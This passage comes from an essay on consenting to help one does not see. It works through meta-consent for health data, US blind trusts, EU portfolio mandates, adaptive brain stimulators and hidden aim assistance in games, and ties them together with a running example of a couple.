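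1. Health authorities decide whether any research may go ahead without consent.
2. They sort the rest into categories by the data it uses (patient records or tissue, say) and by its context (public or private, commercial or non-commercial, national or international).
3. Each person fills in an online table, choosing specific consent, broad consent, blanket consent or blanket refusal for each category.
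4. If a study falls into more than one category, the strictest of the person's choices applies.
5. People who don't fill in the table get reminders, or the system gives them a default of broad consent.
6. Anyone can change their settings later.

Ploug and Holm suggest that people should make this choice when they reach adulthood, perhaps as a legal requirement. They later added that the system should regularly remind people to review their settings.

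The default matters a great deal, because many people will never open the table. The European Union now permits an opt-out system, in which researchers may reuse the health data of people who have not objected. *Developing a Data Trust Model (Not Only) for Sleep Research* criticizes reuse without consent as unnecessary, since surveys keep finding that people are willing to provide their data if asked.

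### What people chose in Denmark and Quebec

Ploug and Holm built a smartphone app to see whether ordinary people could make these choices (*Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, 2017). A polling company invited 1,000 Danish adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and region. Of these, 188 had no smartphone or tablet and 407 declined. The app was completed by 221 people. The table shows some of their choices, in percent.

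| | Never | Ask every time (specific) | Ask rarely (broad) | Always allow (blanket) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic patient record | 0.5 | 40.7 | 17.6 | 41.2 |
| Public research | 1.4 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| Private commercial research | 4.1 | 62.0 | 18.6 | 15.4 |
| Danish research | 1.8 | 35.7 | 24.4 | 38.0 |
| International research | 3.2 | 54.8 | 20.8 | 21.3 |

Hardly anyone refused outright, and about twice as many people wanted researchers to ask every time about commercial research as about public research.

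When a study falls under several rows, the strictest choice applies, so the system would be more demanding than the separate rows make it look. Even a public Danish study of patient records, which falls under three rows, would require researchers to ask or leave out at least 41% of these people, since that many chose "ask every time" or "never" for patient records alone. For a commercial study, the figure would be at least 66%. Each additional category can only raise the figure.

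More than three quarters of the respondents found the choices easy to understand, and 89% thought it important for citizens to have them. But the study did not test whether respondents had understood the choices, and they had all accepted an invitation to try an app. The median time on the page about types of research was 30 seconds. That may be enough for someone with settled views, but it could also mean that people fill in the table as thoughtlessly as they accept a website's terms and conditions.

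Cumyn, Barton and colleagues (2021) gave people more time in *Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data*, holding eight two-hour focus groups with 63 people in Quebec. Half of the groups were for people who had not finished high school. The province was planning a learning health system, in which researchers continually study patients' records and doctors quickly apply the findings.

In the Danish app, people had judged each feature of a study separately. Cumyn and colleagues asked about combinations, since someone might accept genetic research and commercial research but dislike commercial genetic research. They used four yes-or-no features: whether the data identified the person directly, included genetic information, would go to a private company, and would leave Canada. These make 16 combinations. When the answer to all four was no, 87% chose broad approval. Opinions varied much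 more for the other combinations, and people were warier when the data identified them directly, went to a company or left Canada.

Participants also differed in how much they wanted to be involved. Some would have liked their family doctor to choose for them, and one man worried about getting ten emails a day. Most accepted broad consent as a default that people could change, although a few thought nobody should use their data without explicit consent. For the mildest category, almost everyone would have accepted a default that people could not change.

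Many people in the Quebec groups cared more about transparency than consent. They did not need to be asked before every study if they could see who was using their data and why. This is awkward for unnoticed help, because when Nadia tells Paul to act without telling her, she gives up both being asked and being able to see what he does. The groups would probably have urged her to keep some way of checking.

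### Whether general consent can be informed

In the Danish study, 45% of respondents let public researchers use their data for anything without asking again. Ethicists disagree about whether people who give this permission know enough to consent.

Critics say that nobody can give informed consent to something still unspecified. A patient who joins an ordinary trial can learn who is running it, what it is for and what might go wrong, but someone who gives blood to a biobank can't learn these things about studies that don't exist yet. Thompson and McNamee add that some future uses may be unknowable in principle. The difficulty is greater when researchers use machine learning to search data for patterns, because even they may not know what they are looking for. *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* reports the criticism that letting people choose their type of consent doesn't remove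 this difficulty.

A biobank can describe its general risks at the start, which helps donors protect themselves from harm. But Wiertz and Boldt point out that people also use consent to decide which purposes to support. A donor who opposes abortion may not want her blood to help make abortions safer, even if the study could never harm her. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* reports a survey that presented this example and six others to a representative sample of Americans. Broad consent and study-by-study consent were each unacceptable to substantial minorities.

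The philosopher Neil Manson (2019), in *The biobank consent debate*, defends broad consent. He argues that all consent covers a set of acts, wide or narrow, and that a person can be well or poorly informed when she consents to either. If a biobank truthfully tells a donor what kinds of researchers may use her sample and for what kinds of purposes, she can make an informed decision about whether to allow those uses.

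Sheehan and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that only specific consent can be fully informed. People often let others make decisions for them, as when someone asks a friend to order for her in a restaurant. She doesn't need to know what the friend will order, but she should know how the friend will choose and what the friend is trying to achieve. Similarly, a biobank donor should know who decides which studies go ahead and by what rules. Sheehan and colleagues describe the donor as consenting to this system of governance.

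The defenders seem right that consent to a policy can be informed, provided the person knows what the policy is. Their argument is much weaker for blanket consent, which has no limits to know about. A restaurant meal or a gardener's hedge is also easy to check afterwards, whereas a donor may never hear what became of her blood, so she depends much more on the quality of the governance. Nadia depends on it in the same way, but she has no ethics committee.

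Donors often accept uncertainty about future research. In *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*, people in a long-running biobank said they understood why nobody could list every future use. They saw their participation as a bargain that both sides should keep in good faith. They wanted to be asked again if new research would change the basic character of the biobank, which they judged case by case.

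### Manson's objection to the menu

Manson thinks a biobank may offer meta-consent but has no duty to. People's preferences don't settle what a biobank owes them, since a donor might also want a free laptop, and no one would try to settle a dispute about taxation by letting each citizen choose a tax system. In *The ethics of biobanking* (Manson 2019), he suggests "consent à la carte" as a more accurate name.

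Letting donors choose how they are asked also has drawbacks. Anyone who chose broad consent could switch to specific consent at any time, so the biobank would need to be able to ask every donor about every study. If 30,000 donors wanted to decide about each study, researchers would have to wait for 30,000 people to respond. Manson admits that he has no precise figures for any of this.

Ploug and Holm also argue from autonomy that respecting a person's choices should include respecting her choice of how to consent. Manson answers with an example. Ann wants to borrow Ben's camera for a long trip and tells him she will be out of reach, but Ben would rather she called him before using it in the rain. Ann wrongs Ben if she agrees to call and then doesn't, but not if she says she can't promise that and borrows someone else's camera. In the same way, a biobank can offer only broad consent, and people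 who dislike the terms can decline to take part.

Ploug and Holm replied in 2019 with *The biobank consent debate: why 'meta-consent' is still the solution!*, arguing that Manson's account of the costs is incomplete and that his analogy misrepresents how biobanks conduct research. They also argue that meta-consent suits this research better and lets people choose autonomously.

The dispute then turned to whether broad consent expires. Ploug and Holm hold that it does, because a biobank's methods, purposes, data and governance change until they no longer match what the donor agreed to. In *The case against meta-consent*, Manson points out that meta-consent includes broad consent as an option, so its users would have the same problem. Ploug and Holm replied in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* (2020) that a national consent platform would solve this problem.

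Manson seems right about biobanks, because nobody has to give blood to one. His argument doesn't easily apply to ordinary patient records, which he sets aside, because a patient can't decline to have a medical record the way Ben can decline to lend a camera. Reminding people of their consent and telling them what has changed helps with the expiry problem. A platform makes this easy, but a biobank that offered only broad consent could do it too. So the expiry problem is a reason to renew any long-lasting agreement, including Nadia's, and a weaker reason to offer a menu.

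Sheehan and colleagues also ask who should get to design the choice. Airline passengers can decide whether to fly but not where the plane goes, while customers in a sandwich shop choose their own fillings. They think research is more like the flight, since it exists to help future patients and depends on expertise that participants lack. But Nadia's exam week is more like the sandwich. The help is for her and affects her own life, so she has a better claim than a donor to design the agreement. Paul can still say that her conditions are too complicated and that he would rather just cook.

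### Who draws the categories

Whoever writes the menu has a good deal of power over what people can express. Ploug and Holm based theirs on the data in Danish registers and on the kinds of research that came up in Danish public debate. They acknowledge that a real system would need a more rigorous method. Some critics object that any set of categories reflects particular values. Wiertz and Boldt note that a person whose concerns are missing from the menu can choose specific consent for everything, but then she has to deal with all the requests the menu was meant to spare her. They suggest involving the public in drawing up the categories.

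Categories that are clear on a form can also be unclear in practice. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* observes that public institutions now do much of their medical research with private partners, in arrangements that range from informal advice to shared patents. If a donor allows public research but forbids private research, a biobank must decide whether to allow a university study that a drug company partly funds. It can turn down every borderline study, which holds back research, or guess what the donor meant.

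### Nadia fills in the table

Suppose Nadia replaces her January agreement with a table of her own.

| Area | Her setting | Nearest type in health research |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Help me without telling me | Broad consent |
| Schedule | Help me without telling me | Broad consent |
| Money | Tell me before you do anything | Specific consent |
| Friendships | Don't | Blanket refusal |

Setting a procedure for each area goes further than naming the domain in which a deception may occur, and it settles many ordinary cases. Paul can cook her favorite dinner to cheer her up, or move the plumber's visit, without telling her. He has to tell her before he pays an exam fee out of her savings. He can't ask her friend Lena to be especially nice to her this week, however much good it would do.

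The table doesn't mention family, so it leaves open whether Paul may ask Nadia's mother to hold back news. Ploug and Holm's default for people who haven't chosen is broad consent, which makes sense for research because other patients lose out if too few people take part. But only Nadia loses out if Paul doesn't phone her mother, so the better default for help that someone won't notice is to ask them first.

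Some acts touch two areas. If the plumber charges £40 for a late change, moving the visit involves both schedule and money. Under Ploug and Holm's rule the stricter setting applies, so Paul must either tell Nadia about the charge or leave the appointment as it is. He can't explain the charge without mentioning the plumber, so if he tells her, she will notice the help. The rule protects her control over money but takes away some of the unnoticed help she asked for, and she might well have preferred an exception for small sums.

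She could avoid such surprises by choosing a setting for each combination, as people did in Quebec. But an act can involve any of 15 combinations of her four areas, 11 of which include more than one area, and very few couples would do this. A simple limit, such as "tell me about anything over £50", would probably help her more.

The decision is harder when Paul isn't sure whether an act touches a second area. Lena usually drops in on Thursdays. Paul keeps Thursday evening free for study by telling Nadia that he has booked the two of them a quiet night in. He has changed only Nadia's schedule, but as a result she doesn't see Lena. If such side effects count, the ban on interfering with her friendships also covers much of her schedule, because a friend might have come round on almost any evening. If they don't count, Paul could gradually weaken a friendship he dislikes without breaking the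 rules or ever speaking to Lena.

The rule about the strictest setting can't help here, because it only applies once somebody has decided which areas an act belongs to. Paul decides this for Nadia, and she can't correct a decision she doesn't know he has made. A reasonable reading might be that an act touches friendships if Paul does it partly for its effect on them, or if he can see that the effect will last. One missed Thursday before an exam would be fine, but three months of missed Thursdays would not. This still takes judgment, as it did when biobank participants asked whether new research would change the character of their bargain.

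### When the help changes the person who agreed to it

Nadia's settings for unseen help are less secure than a donor's settings for health data, because a study of blood the donor gave 15 years ago seldom changes her. *Open consent, biobanking and data protection law* explains that medical research traditionally acted on a person's body, but genetic research can use samples and data without the person being there. Research does sometimes affect the donor. Researchers may tell her about a disease risk they have found, or she may become so worried about who sees her data that she stops being frank with her doctor. But normally, when a reminder prompts her to review her settings, the research has not influenced what she thinks of them.

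Paul is trying to improve Nadia's mood, and she will be in that improved mood when she reviews the table. After three years of calm exam weeks, she may choose "help me without telling me" again because life has been going smoothly, without realizing how much of that was Paul's doing. She may also be out of practice at clearing her own week, which would make it harder to refuse his help. Her renewed consent would be partly a result of the help it is supposed to authorize. A reminder to check her settings would be more useful if she first read a list of what Paul had done, or got through one exam without him.

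## Blind trusts and money managed without asking

Nadia has given Paul a standing delegation, meaning he has continuing authority to act on her behalf without asking each time. People have long given others such authority over their money, and lawyers have worked out in detail what should come with it. In two modern arrangements, the owner doesn't see the manager's decisions when they are made. American officials can put their investments into a qualified blind trust, whose trustee buys and sells without telling them what they own. European investors can give a firm a discretionary mandate, under which it trades for them and reports afterwards.

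### Why an official should not know what he owns

Suppose Daniel becomes a senior official at the US Department of Transportation. He owns $4 million of airline shares and $1 million of other investments, so a decision about airports could make him richer. Federal law makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in matters that affect their own financial interests, so Daniel would have to stay out of much of his job. He could sell the shares. Or he could transfer everything to a trustee, who would gradually replace it with investments Daniel knows nothing about, so that he couldn't favor a company because he owned part of it.

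Congress created these trusts in 1978. The current statute is 5 U.S.C. 13104(f), in the section titled *Contents of reports* on govinfo. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees executive branch ethics rules, has added stricter regulations, which are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Unlike Nadia's ignorance, which is meant to benefit her, Daniel's is meant to protect the public, so he isn't free to change his mind and look. He must not ask about the holdings, and he must take reasonable steps to avoid learning about them by accident. If he breaks these rules, the Attorney General can sue him for penalties of up to $10,000 for a deliberate violation and $5,000 for a negligent one, before adjustment for inflation.

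### What Daniel and the trustee may tell each other

Daniel proposes a trustee and OGE decides whether to approve it. The statute allows a financial institution, lawyer, accountant, broker or investment adviser, but rules out relatives, business partners and anyone who has worked for him. OGE is stricter and ordinarily accepts only banks and investment advisers in which no individual owns or controls more than 10%. The candidate must describe its past and current dealings with Daniel's family and sign a certificate of independence.

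When Daniel interviews candidates, he may say that he wants income, growth or safety. He may not ask for a particular split between stocks and bonds, or for stocks in a particular industry. Once the trust exists, OGE forbids him to discuss it with the trustee aloud. He may write to the trustee only with OGE's advance approval, and only to

- ask for cash;
- describe his general financial needs;
- report that a new law or rule forbids him to hold some asset;
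- order the sale of an asset he originally put in, if it conflicts with duties he has taken on since.

The trustee tells Daniel the total value of the trust every quarter and its income every year, along with the figures he needs for his taxes. These reports never name a holding. But the trustee must promptly tell Daniel and OGE when it has sold all of an original asset, or when what remains is worth less than $1,000.

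OGE certifies the trust agreement before anyone signs it. For senators, the Senate Ethics Committee approves it instead. Each year the trustee certifies to OGE that it has followed the rules, and must open the trust's books whenever OGE asks. Daniel may not see what OGE finds there. If OGE finds a violation, it can dismiss the trustee or withdraw the trust's certification.

The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Model Qualified Blind Trust Provisions* (2025) provides the text of the agreement. Daniel can end the trust by written notice after he leaves office, or revoke it sooner. Within 30 days of the trust ending, he must give OGE a list of its assets and their value ranges, which the public can read. The trustee, who until then has owed him only the periodic figures, must give him a full account and hand over the assets.

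Daniel therefore knows from the start that he will eventually learn everything. Nadia's agreement could include a similar term. Instead of explaining himself after every exam, Paul could keep his notes and show her all of them when she ends the arrangement. She would wait much longer for the truth, perhaps years.

### How blind the trust is

The trust is not blind on the first day, because Daniel knows what he put in. In the Federal Register's *Executive Branch Qualified Trusts* (2012), OGE called "actual 'blindness'" the most significant objective and expected the trustee to dispose of some or all of the original assets over time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Use of Blind Trusts By Federal Officials* explains that the trust "eventually" becomes blind as the trustee sells old assets and buys new ones. The model agreement sets no deadline for this.

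Meanwhile, Daniel can work out much of what the trust still holds. The trustee must tell him when the airline shares are gone, so if he has heard nothing, he still owns some. He can get a rough idea of how many from the quarterly totals. Suppose airline shares rise by 20% in a quarter when nothing else moves much. If the trustee has kept them all, the trust grows by 16%, from $5 million to $5.8 million. If the trustee had already moved 90% of them into other investments, it grows by only about 1.6%. A family business would be even harder to hide, since it may take years to sell and the local paper might report the sale.

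Signing a blind trust agreement does not by itself make Daniel ignorant of what he owns, so the statute sensibly counts an original asset as his own financial interest until the trustee notifies him that it is gone or nearly worthless. Until then he has to keep out of decisions that affect airlines, just as if he had no trust.

Officials who want protection immediately can use a qualified diversified trust. It may start only with easily traded securities, and none can come from the official's main area of responsibility. No more than 5% of its starting value can be in any one company, and no more than 20% in any one sector. The trustee doesn't report sales of original assets and files the official's personal tax return. The official knows what the trust held at the start, but no single company in it matters much to his wealth.

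Either kind of trust still depends on people's honesty, because OGE sees the letters they submit to it but has no record of their private conversations. The Senate Ethics Committee also warns that a blind trust can be expensive and time-consuming, and that selling a single troublesome asset may be a better solution.

### A portfolio that falls from 100,000 to 89,000 euros

Most investors who delegate want someone else to do the work and have no reason to stay ignorant. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) governs what a firm owes a client whose money it manages at its own discretion. The two sign a written agreement listing the kinds of investment and transaction the firm may use, and any it may not. Suppose Marta gives a firm 100,000 euros to invest at moderate risk in shares and bonds, but not in derivatives. They agree to compare the results with a benchmark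 index that is half shares and half bonds, and the firm then trades without asking her.

Article 60 requires the firm to send Marta a statement, normally every three months. The British version of the rule, which Better Regulation reproduces in *Reporting obligations in respect of portfolio management*, calls for a "fair and balanced review" of what the firm did and how the portfolio performed. The statement covers each holding, the fees, the trades and the comparison with the benchmark. Marta doesn't see trades as they happen, but she can examine each one within a few months. This satisfies Bovens's condition that a watchful person must be able to identify each hidden act. Daniel can't identify such acts until his trust ends.

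A portfolio can lose a lot of value in three months, so Article 62 also requires the firm to tell Marta when hers has fallen 10% since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. The warning is due by the end of the business day on which the portfolio crosses the threshold.

| Date | Value in euros | Change since start of quarter | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 100,000 | – | Record the value, which sets the threshold at 90,000 |
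| 10 February | 93,000 | −7% | Nothing |
| 3 March | 89,000 | −11% | Notify Marta by the end of the day |
| End of March | 91,500 | −8.5% | Prepare the quarterly statement |
| Start of April | 91,500 | – | Record the value, which sets a new threshold at 82,350 |

Marta learns from the notice on 3 March that she has lost money, but not whether the firm is at fault. If the benchmark has fallen by 13%, the firm has done better than the market. If the benchmark has risen, she should ask questions. She would get no notice if the portfolio's value stayed the same while the benchmark gained 15%, although a manager who followed the benchmark would have made her 15,000 euros.

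Slow losses can also fail to trigger a notice because the threshold resets every quarter. A portfolio could fall from 100,000 to 91,000 euros in one quarter and to 82,000 in the next. The thresholds would be 90,000 and 81,900, so Marta would lose 18% without receiving a notice. Her quarterly statements would still show the losses, so the notice works well only as an addition to them.

EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to abolish the notice. The aim was to prevent panic selling when markets are volatile, according to *EU reaches political agreement on the Retail Investment Strategy* (2025), from the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL. A client may do worse because someone told her something true at a bad moment.

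The abolition seems to have failed for unrelated reasons. The law firm Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) describes a package of two laws, a directive that would change the rules for investment firms and a regulation on product information. The European Parliament adopted the regulation in November 2026 but voted down the directive, as Mulder (2026) reports in *EU Friday*, so the 10% notice appears to remain in force. Mulder describes a fight over whether funds must prove that they offer value for money, and Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) mentions complaints about too much bureaucracy and too little protection. The vote is therefore not much evidence that anyone wanted to keep the notice.

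### The duties behind both arrangements

Marta's firm acts on her behalf as her agent, and she is its principal. Daniel's trustee holds legal title to the assets but must manage them for his benefit. Agents and trustees are both fiduciaries, which means they must put someone else's interests before their own in the matters entrusted to them. The details vary between countries, but the main duties are much the same.

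As a fiduciary, Marta's firm owes her loyalty, so it must act in her best interests and may not keep a commission from a fund for investing her money there. It must also stay within the mandate, so buying derivatives would break the agreement even if the firm made a profit, and Marta could claim back any loss.

Fiduciaries must also keep records and account for what they have done. These records matter because neither Marta nor Daniel is guaranteed success. Under the model blind trust, the trustee is not liable for a loss if it acted in good faith and with the ordinary diligence of a prudent person. Anyone judging whether it did so needs to know what the trustee bought, when, and on what information, not just how much it lost.

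A principal can generally end an agent's authority at any time. In common-law countries this usually holds even if she promised not to, although she may then owe the agent compensation. The main exception is authority that the agent holds as security for its own interests, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's property. By contrast, someone who creates a trust can give up the power to end it, though OGE's model agreement lets the official keep that power.

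An agent must normally also tell the principal whatever she would want to know about the work, and the blind trust suspends most of this duty. OGE can inspect the books instead, but it mainly checks that Daniel has stayed ignorant and the trustee independent, not that his money is well invested. If the trustee is honest but mediocre, Daniel can judge the work only by the quarterly total. Marta is better protected because she gets the details herself and financial supervisors inspect the firm partly for her sake.

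### Whether Nadia could have the same protection

The law accepts unseen decisions in both cases under similar conditions. The owner sets the purpose beforehand, can measure the results, and can dismiss whoever makes the decisions. An outsider can inspect the records. Nadia can dismiss Paul, and a friend could inspect his dated notes, much as an auditor might read an AI helper's logs. The friend would have to look out for Nadia's interests, though, as well as check that she hadn't peeked.

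The results of Paul's help are much harder to measure than the returns on Marta's investments. If Marta's bonds gain 500 euros and her shares lose 400, she is 100 euros better off, but Nadia can't subtract three missed evenings with Lena from a five-point rise in her exam mark. She also has no benchmark, because it would have to be the same week without Paul's help.

Even investors care about things that the total leaves out. Marta might refuse to own shares in arms manufacturers, however profitable, and write that exclusion into the mandate. Nadia does the same when she marks her friendships off limits in her table of settings, which she borrowed from meta-consent. Exclusions like these work without a common measure of success.

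Nadia could also use the threshold notice for side effects that Paul can count. She might say, "Tell me if you've kept more than two friends away in a month, or spent more than £100." She would then learn about the three months of missed Thursdays. Paul could wait until the day after the exam to tell her, to avoid the equivalent of panic selling. But the notice would cover only the losses she had thought to count, and it would have the same weakness as Marta's if the harm built up slowly.

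Loyalty is hard to check in a marriage. Marta's firm has to keep her money separate from its own, so an inspector can see if any has moved across. Nadia and Paul share their evenings, so when he keeps Thursday free for her to study, he also gets an evening without Lena. If he dislikes Lena, nobody could tell from his note which reason he acted on. A rule against relatives, like the one for blind trusts, would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also remove most of the help.

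A trustee also doesn't change what the owner wants. Daniel asks for growth, and the bank has little chance to talk him out of it, since OGE screens their letters and forbids them to speak to each other. When he reads the final account, he can judge it by the aims he started with. Marta has less protection. Her firm could persuade her that she is comfortable with more risk and have her sign a new mandate. It could then make trades, with her consent, that the old mandate would have ruled out.

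Paul has far more influence over Nadia, whose renewed consent may be partly a result of his help. The duty of loyalty assumes that the agent doesn't set the principal's interests. Paul can give Nadia exactly what she wants now and still have unintentionally led her away from what she wanted in January. If she wrote down her aims in January and left the paper with her friend, the friend could at least see later that they had changed. But people change their minds about how they want to live, and the friend couldn't tell from the paper whether Nadia would have changed hers without Paul.

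## Brain stimulators and video games that adjust themselves

Marta's firm makes few enough trades in a quarter that it can list them for her. Some machines help people far more often than that. A new kind of brain implant for Parkinson's disease changes its current every few minutes or more often, and some shooting games bend a weak player's bullets toward the target. A person can agree to either kind of help in general and still miss nearly every instance of it.

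A patient with a brain stimulator overlooks the changes in current because they are frequent and automatic, and noticing one would do no harm. Game designers, by contrast, hide aiming help on purpose because they fear that players would enjoy winning less if they knew about it.

### A current that follows the brain

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in an area deep in the brain that helps control movement, and an implanted battery unit sends current through them. A conventional stimulator delivers the same current day and night, although Parkinson's symptoms rise and fall with sleep, activity and each dose of medicine. Too little current leaves the patient slow and stiff, and too much can cause slurred speech or involuntary movements.

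An adaptive stimulator uses its electrodes to record brain activity as well as stimulate. According to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), most systems track beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second. This rhythm is stronger when patients are slow and stiff, and weakens when medicine or stimulation relieves these symptoms.

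Suppose Erik has Parkinson's. His neurologist finds that 2 milliamps is the least current that helps him and 3 milliamps is the most he can take without side effects, so she sets those as the limits. She then measures how much his beta activity varies and puts it on a scale from 0 to 100. She can choose between two modes:

- **Dual threshold.** She sets thresholds at about 20 and 80. Above 80 the current climbs toward 3 milliamps, below 20 it falls toward 2, and in between it stays where it is. The current changes over minutes, roughly following the effect of his medicine.
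- **Single threshold.** She sets one threshold at about 50, and the current rises quickly whenever beta activity stays above it for more than about half a second.

Erik's heartbeat or movements can contaminate the recording of beta activity and trigger the stimulator needlessly. Beta activity is also a poor guide to tremor, and it drifts as the disease and the medicine change, so the neurologist has to review the thresholds from time to time. But a false reading can't push the current above 3 milliamps. The limits protect Erik much as the ban on derivatives protects Marta, without anyone having to watch each adjustment.

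### The trial behind the treatment

The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), by Helen Bronte-Stewart and colleagues, reports the main trial, ADAPT-PD. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the researchers enrolled 68 people in the US, Canada and Europe who were already doing well on conventional stimulation. Participants who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days in each, in random order and without knowing which one was on. The rest used the one mode they tolerated. Everyone kept a diary of their good hours, when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome involuntary movements.

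The researchers counted a participant as a success if they lost less than two good hours a day on adaptive stimulation compared with conventional stimulation. They chose the two-hour limit after the fact. By this standard, 91% succeeded in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode, so the headline result is that adaptive stimulation was not much worse for most people who could tolerate it.

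In a conference summary, Bronte-Stewart reported an average gain of 1.4 good hours a day in dual-threshold mode and 0.6 in single-threshold mode. Individual results varied a great deal, though. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that in dual-threshold mode 22 people had more good hours and 13 had fewer, while in single-threshold mode 13 had more and 16 had fewer.

Of the 45 people who entered the long-term phase, 44 stayed on adaptive stimulation. This is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems, because the researchers had already excluded about a third of the original 68 participants, who could not tolerate the adaptive mode or whose brain signal was too poor. Participants also knew when they had moved from conventional to adaptive stimulation, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting it. About 45% preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them fewer good hours.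 Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these people may have valued steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control, which the diary didn't record.

A blinded trial by Oehrn and colleagues is better evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on belief. Patients switched between adaptive and conventional stimulation without knowing which they were getting, and they spent less time with their most bothersome symptoms on the adaptive setting. But the trial had only four patients, according to Omnicuris' *Adaptive deep brain stimulation brings personalised feedback controlled Parkinson therapy closer*.

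### What Erik agrees to and what he can check

Erik agrees to the operation, to the adaptive mode and to a range of current, and the stimulator then makes changes that nobody asks him about. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews that covered this issue, among other topics, with 23 researchers working on conditions including Parkinson's, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Of these researchers, 74% were worried about informed consent. One doubted that a patient could robustly consent to moment-to-moment changes, since "it's almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point".

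Another proposed that the stimulator alert the patient before it changes the current, so that the patient could override it. The patient would then consent to each change rather than to changes in general, and the current would work just as well. But an alert every few minutes would be unbearable, and Erik would soon dismiss them unread. An alert when the current had stayed at its upper limit for, say, an hour would be more useful.

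The right to stop unseen adjustments is worth much more to someone like Erik if he can keep the ordinary treatment. One researcher told Muñoz and colleagues that patients in their trials carried a controller and could return to conventional stimulation whenever they liked. The patients in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* could only turn the stimulator on or off. People with Parkinson's rarely turned it off, because their symptoms would come back. Nadia would likewise find it easier to call off Paul's secret arrangements if she didn't also have to give up his cooking.

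Many patients don't want much control over their stimulators. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Klein in which most people with conventional stimulators preferred to leave the settings mainly to clinicians. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control*, patients came to want less control over the months of follow-up. The researchers caution that the follow-up was short and that taking part may have made patients trust the team more. They also expect preferences to change as patients learn about the stimulator, which is a reason to ask patients again, after some months with it, how much control they want.

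Erik can also find out afterwards what happened. The implant stores recordings of his brain activity, and clinicians look at them when they review the thresholds. If he felt unusually stiff on Tuesday, he could ask the clinic whether the recordings explain it. This roughly meets Bovens's condition for hidden acts, although Erik needs a specialist to interpret the data.

A record kept to protect him can also expose private information. In the interviews, 91% of the researchers mentioned privacy and security, more than any other concern, and one asked whether stored brain data might be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Paul's dated notes pose a similar, smaller risk, because a friend who reads them to check on Paul also learns how badly Nadia was coping.

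*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (Lavazza, 2018) argues that implants should be able to detect and stop any change to a person's brain function that the person has not authorized. Lavazza is thinking largely of intruders. Erik's limits make this rule easy to apply to the current, because he did not agree to anything above 3 milliamps. The rule would not stop a current that was within his limits but wrong for the moment, which is the more likely failure when the brain signal is misleading.

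### When the current changes a mood

Some of the researchers Muñoz and colleagues interviewed thought consent would be harder for psychiatric patients. One imagined a patient saying that a tremor "doesn't represent me", while mood, anxiety and energy are much closer to a person's core sense of being. Another asked how anyone would define the normal amount of worry about contamination for someone with OCD, whereas it is fairly clear that a hand should not shake.

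A third gave an example of what could go wrong. A patient is very happy during a weekend at a family wedding, and the stimulator registers this as the start of hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood. It changes the stimulation, and the patient's depression or OCD returns in the middle of the party. Because the change is automatic, the patient and the clinician may not realize what caused the relapse.

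Giving the patient more control is an obvious remedy, but stimulation for OCD can target the brain's reward circuit, and some researchers feared that patients would overuse it. Overstimulation there can also cause mania, which impairs the judgment the patient would need to turn it down. So the people whose sense of self is most at stake may have the least say over each adjustment. Muñoz and colleagues recommend deciding early when the patient and the clinician may each intervene. The patient could also choose a close caregiver to help adjust the stimulation, much like the confidant Alfano suggested.

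Knowing about the adjustments could also matter more here. Erik loses nothing by knowing why his hand is steady, but someone who knows that a stimulator adjusts her mood may wonder whether her happiness is really hers, and this doubt could spoil some of the benefit. This is still a guess, because adaptive stimulation for mood is experimental. Nadia should still reconsider her table of settings, where she let Paul adjust her mood as freely as her schedule. She would keep her free Tuesday even after learning that he moved the plumber's visit, but if she learned that he arranged a cheerful evening to settle her nerves, she might think differently about how cheerful she was.

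### Bullets that bend

Suppose Nadia plays an online shooting game against Lena, who is much better at it. Without help, Nadia loses every match and both get bored. In *Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games*, Vicencio-Moreira (2016) tested several kinds of aiming help for such pairs. Bullet magnetism curves bullets into the target when they would otherwise narrowly miss. An area cursor enlarges the region around the crosshair that counts as a hit. In a realistic game, neither technique made matches closer at first. Stronger versions did, including one that combined bullet magnetism with changes to shot damage and clues to the opponent's location. Players of all abilities enjoyed those matches more.

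Designers usually keep such help subtle. SurfNet's *Player Balancing Techniques for Games* explains that older ways of evening out a match can be too obvious and change the nature of the game. Designers also worry that a weaker player who knows about the help will take less pride in winning, and that a stronger one will feel cheated.

For a student dissertation, *Assistance in Games*, Lusty (2026) built a platform game in three versions, with no help, visible help and invisible help. Invisible help improved players' experience and their perception of their own skill. If they thought they were more skilled because they didn't know about the help, part of the benefit was a mistaken belief about how well they had played. Nadia made the same mistake when she told a friend that she had managed alone.

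### Telling the players

Researchers have tested whether the help must be hidden from players. *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience in a Multiplayer First-Person Shooter* (Depping, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016) studied disclosure in the kind of game where designers most wanted to avoid it. *Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games* (Gordon, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten experiments on helping weaker players in shooting and racing games. It found that disclosing the help did not reduce enjoyment, and that in several experiments players who knew about it felt more competent. It also rejected the idea that help stunts a player's skill, which slightly eases the worry that Nadia will forget how to clear her own week.

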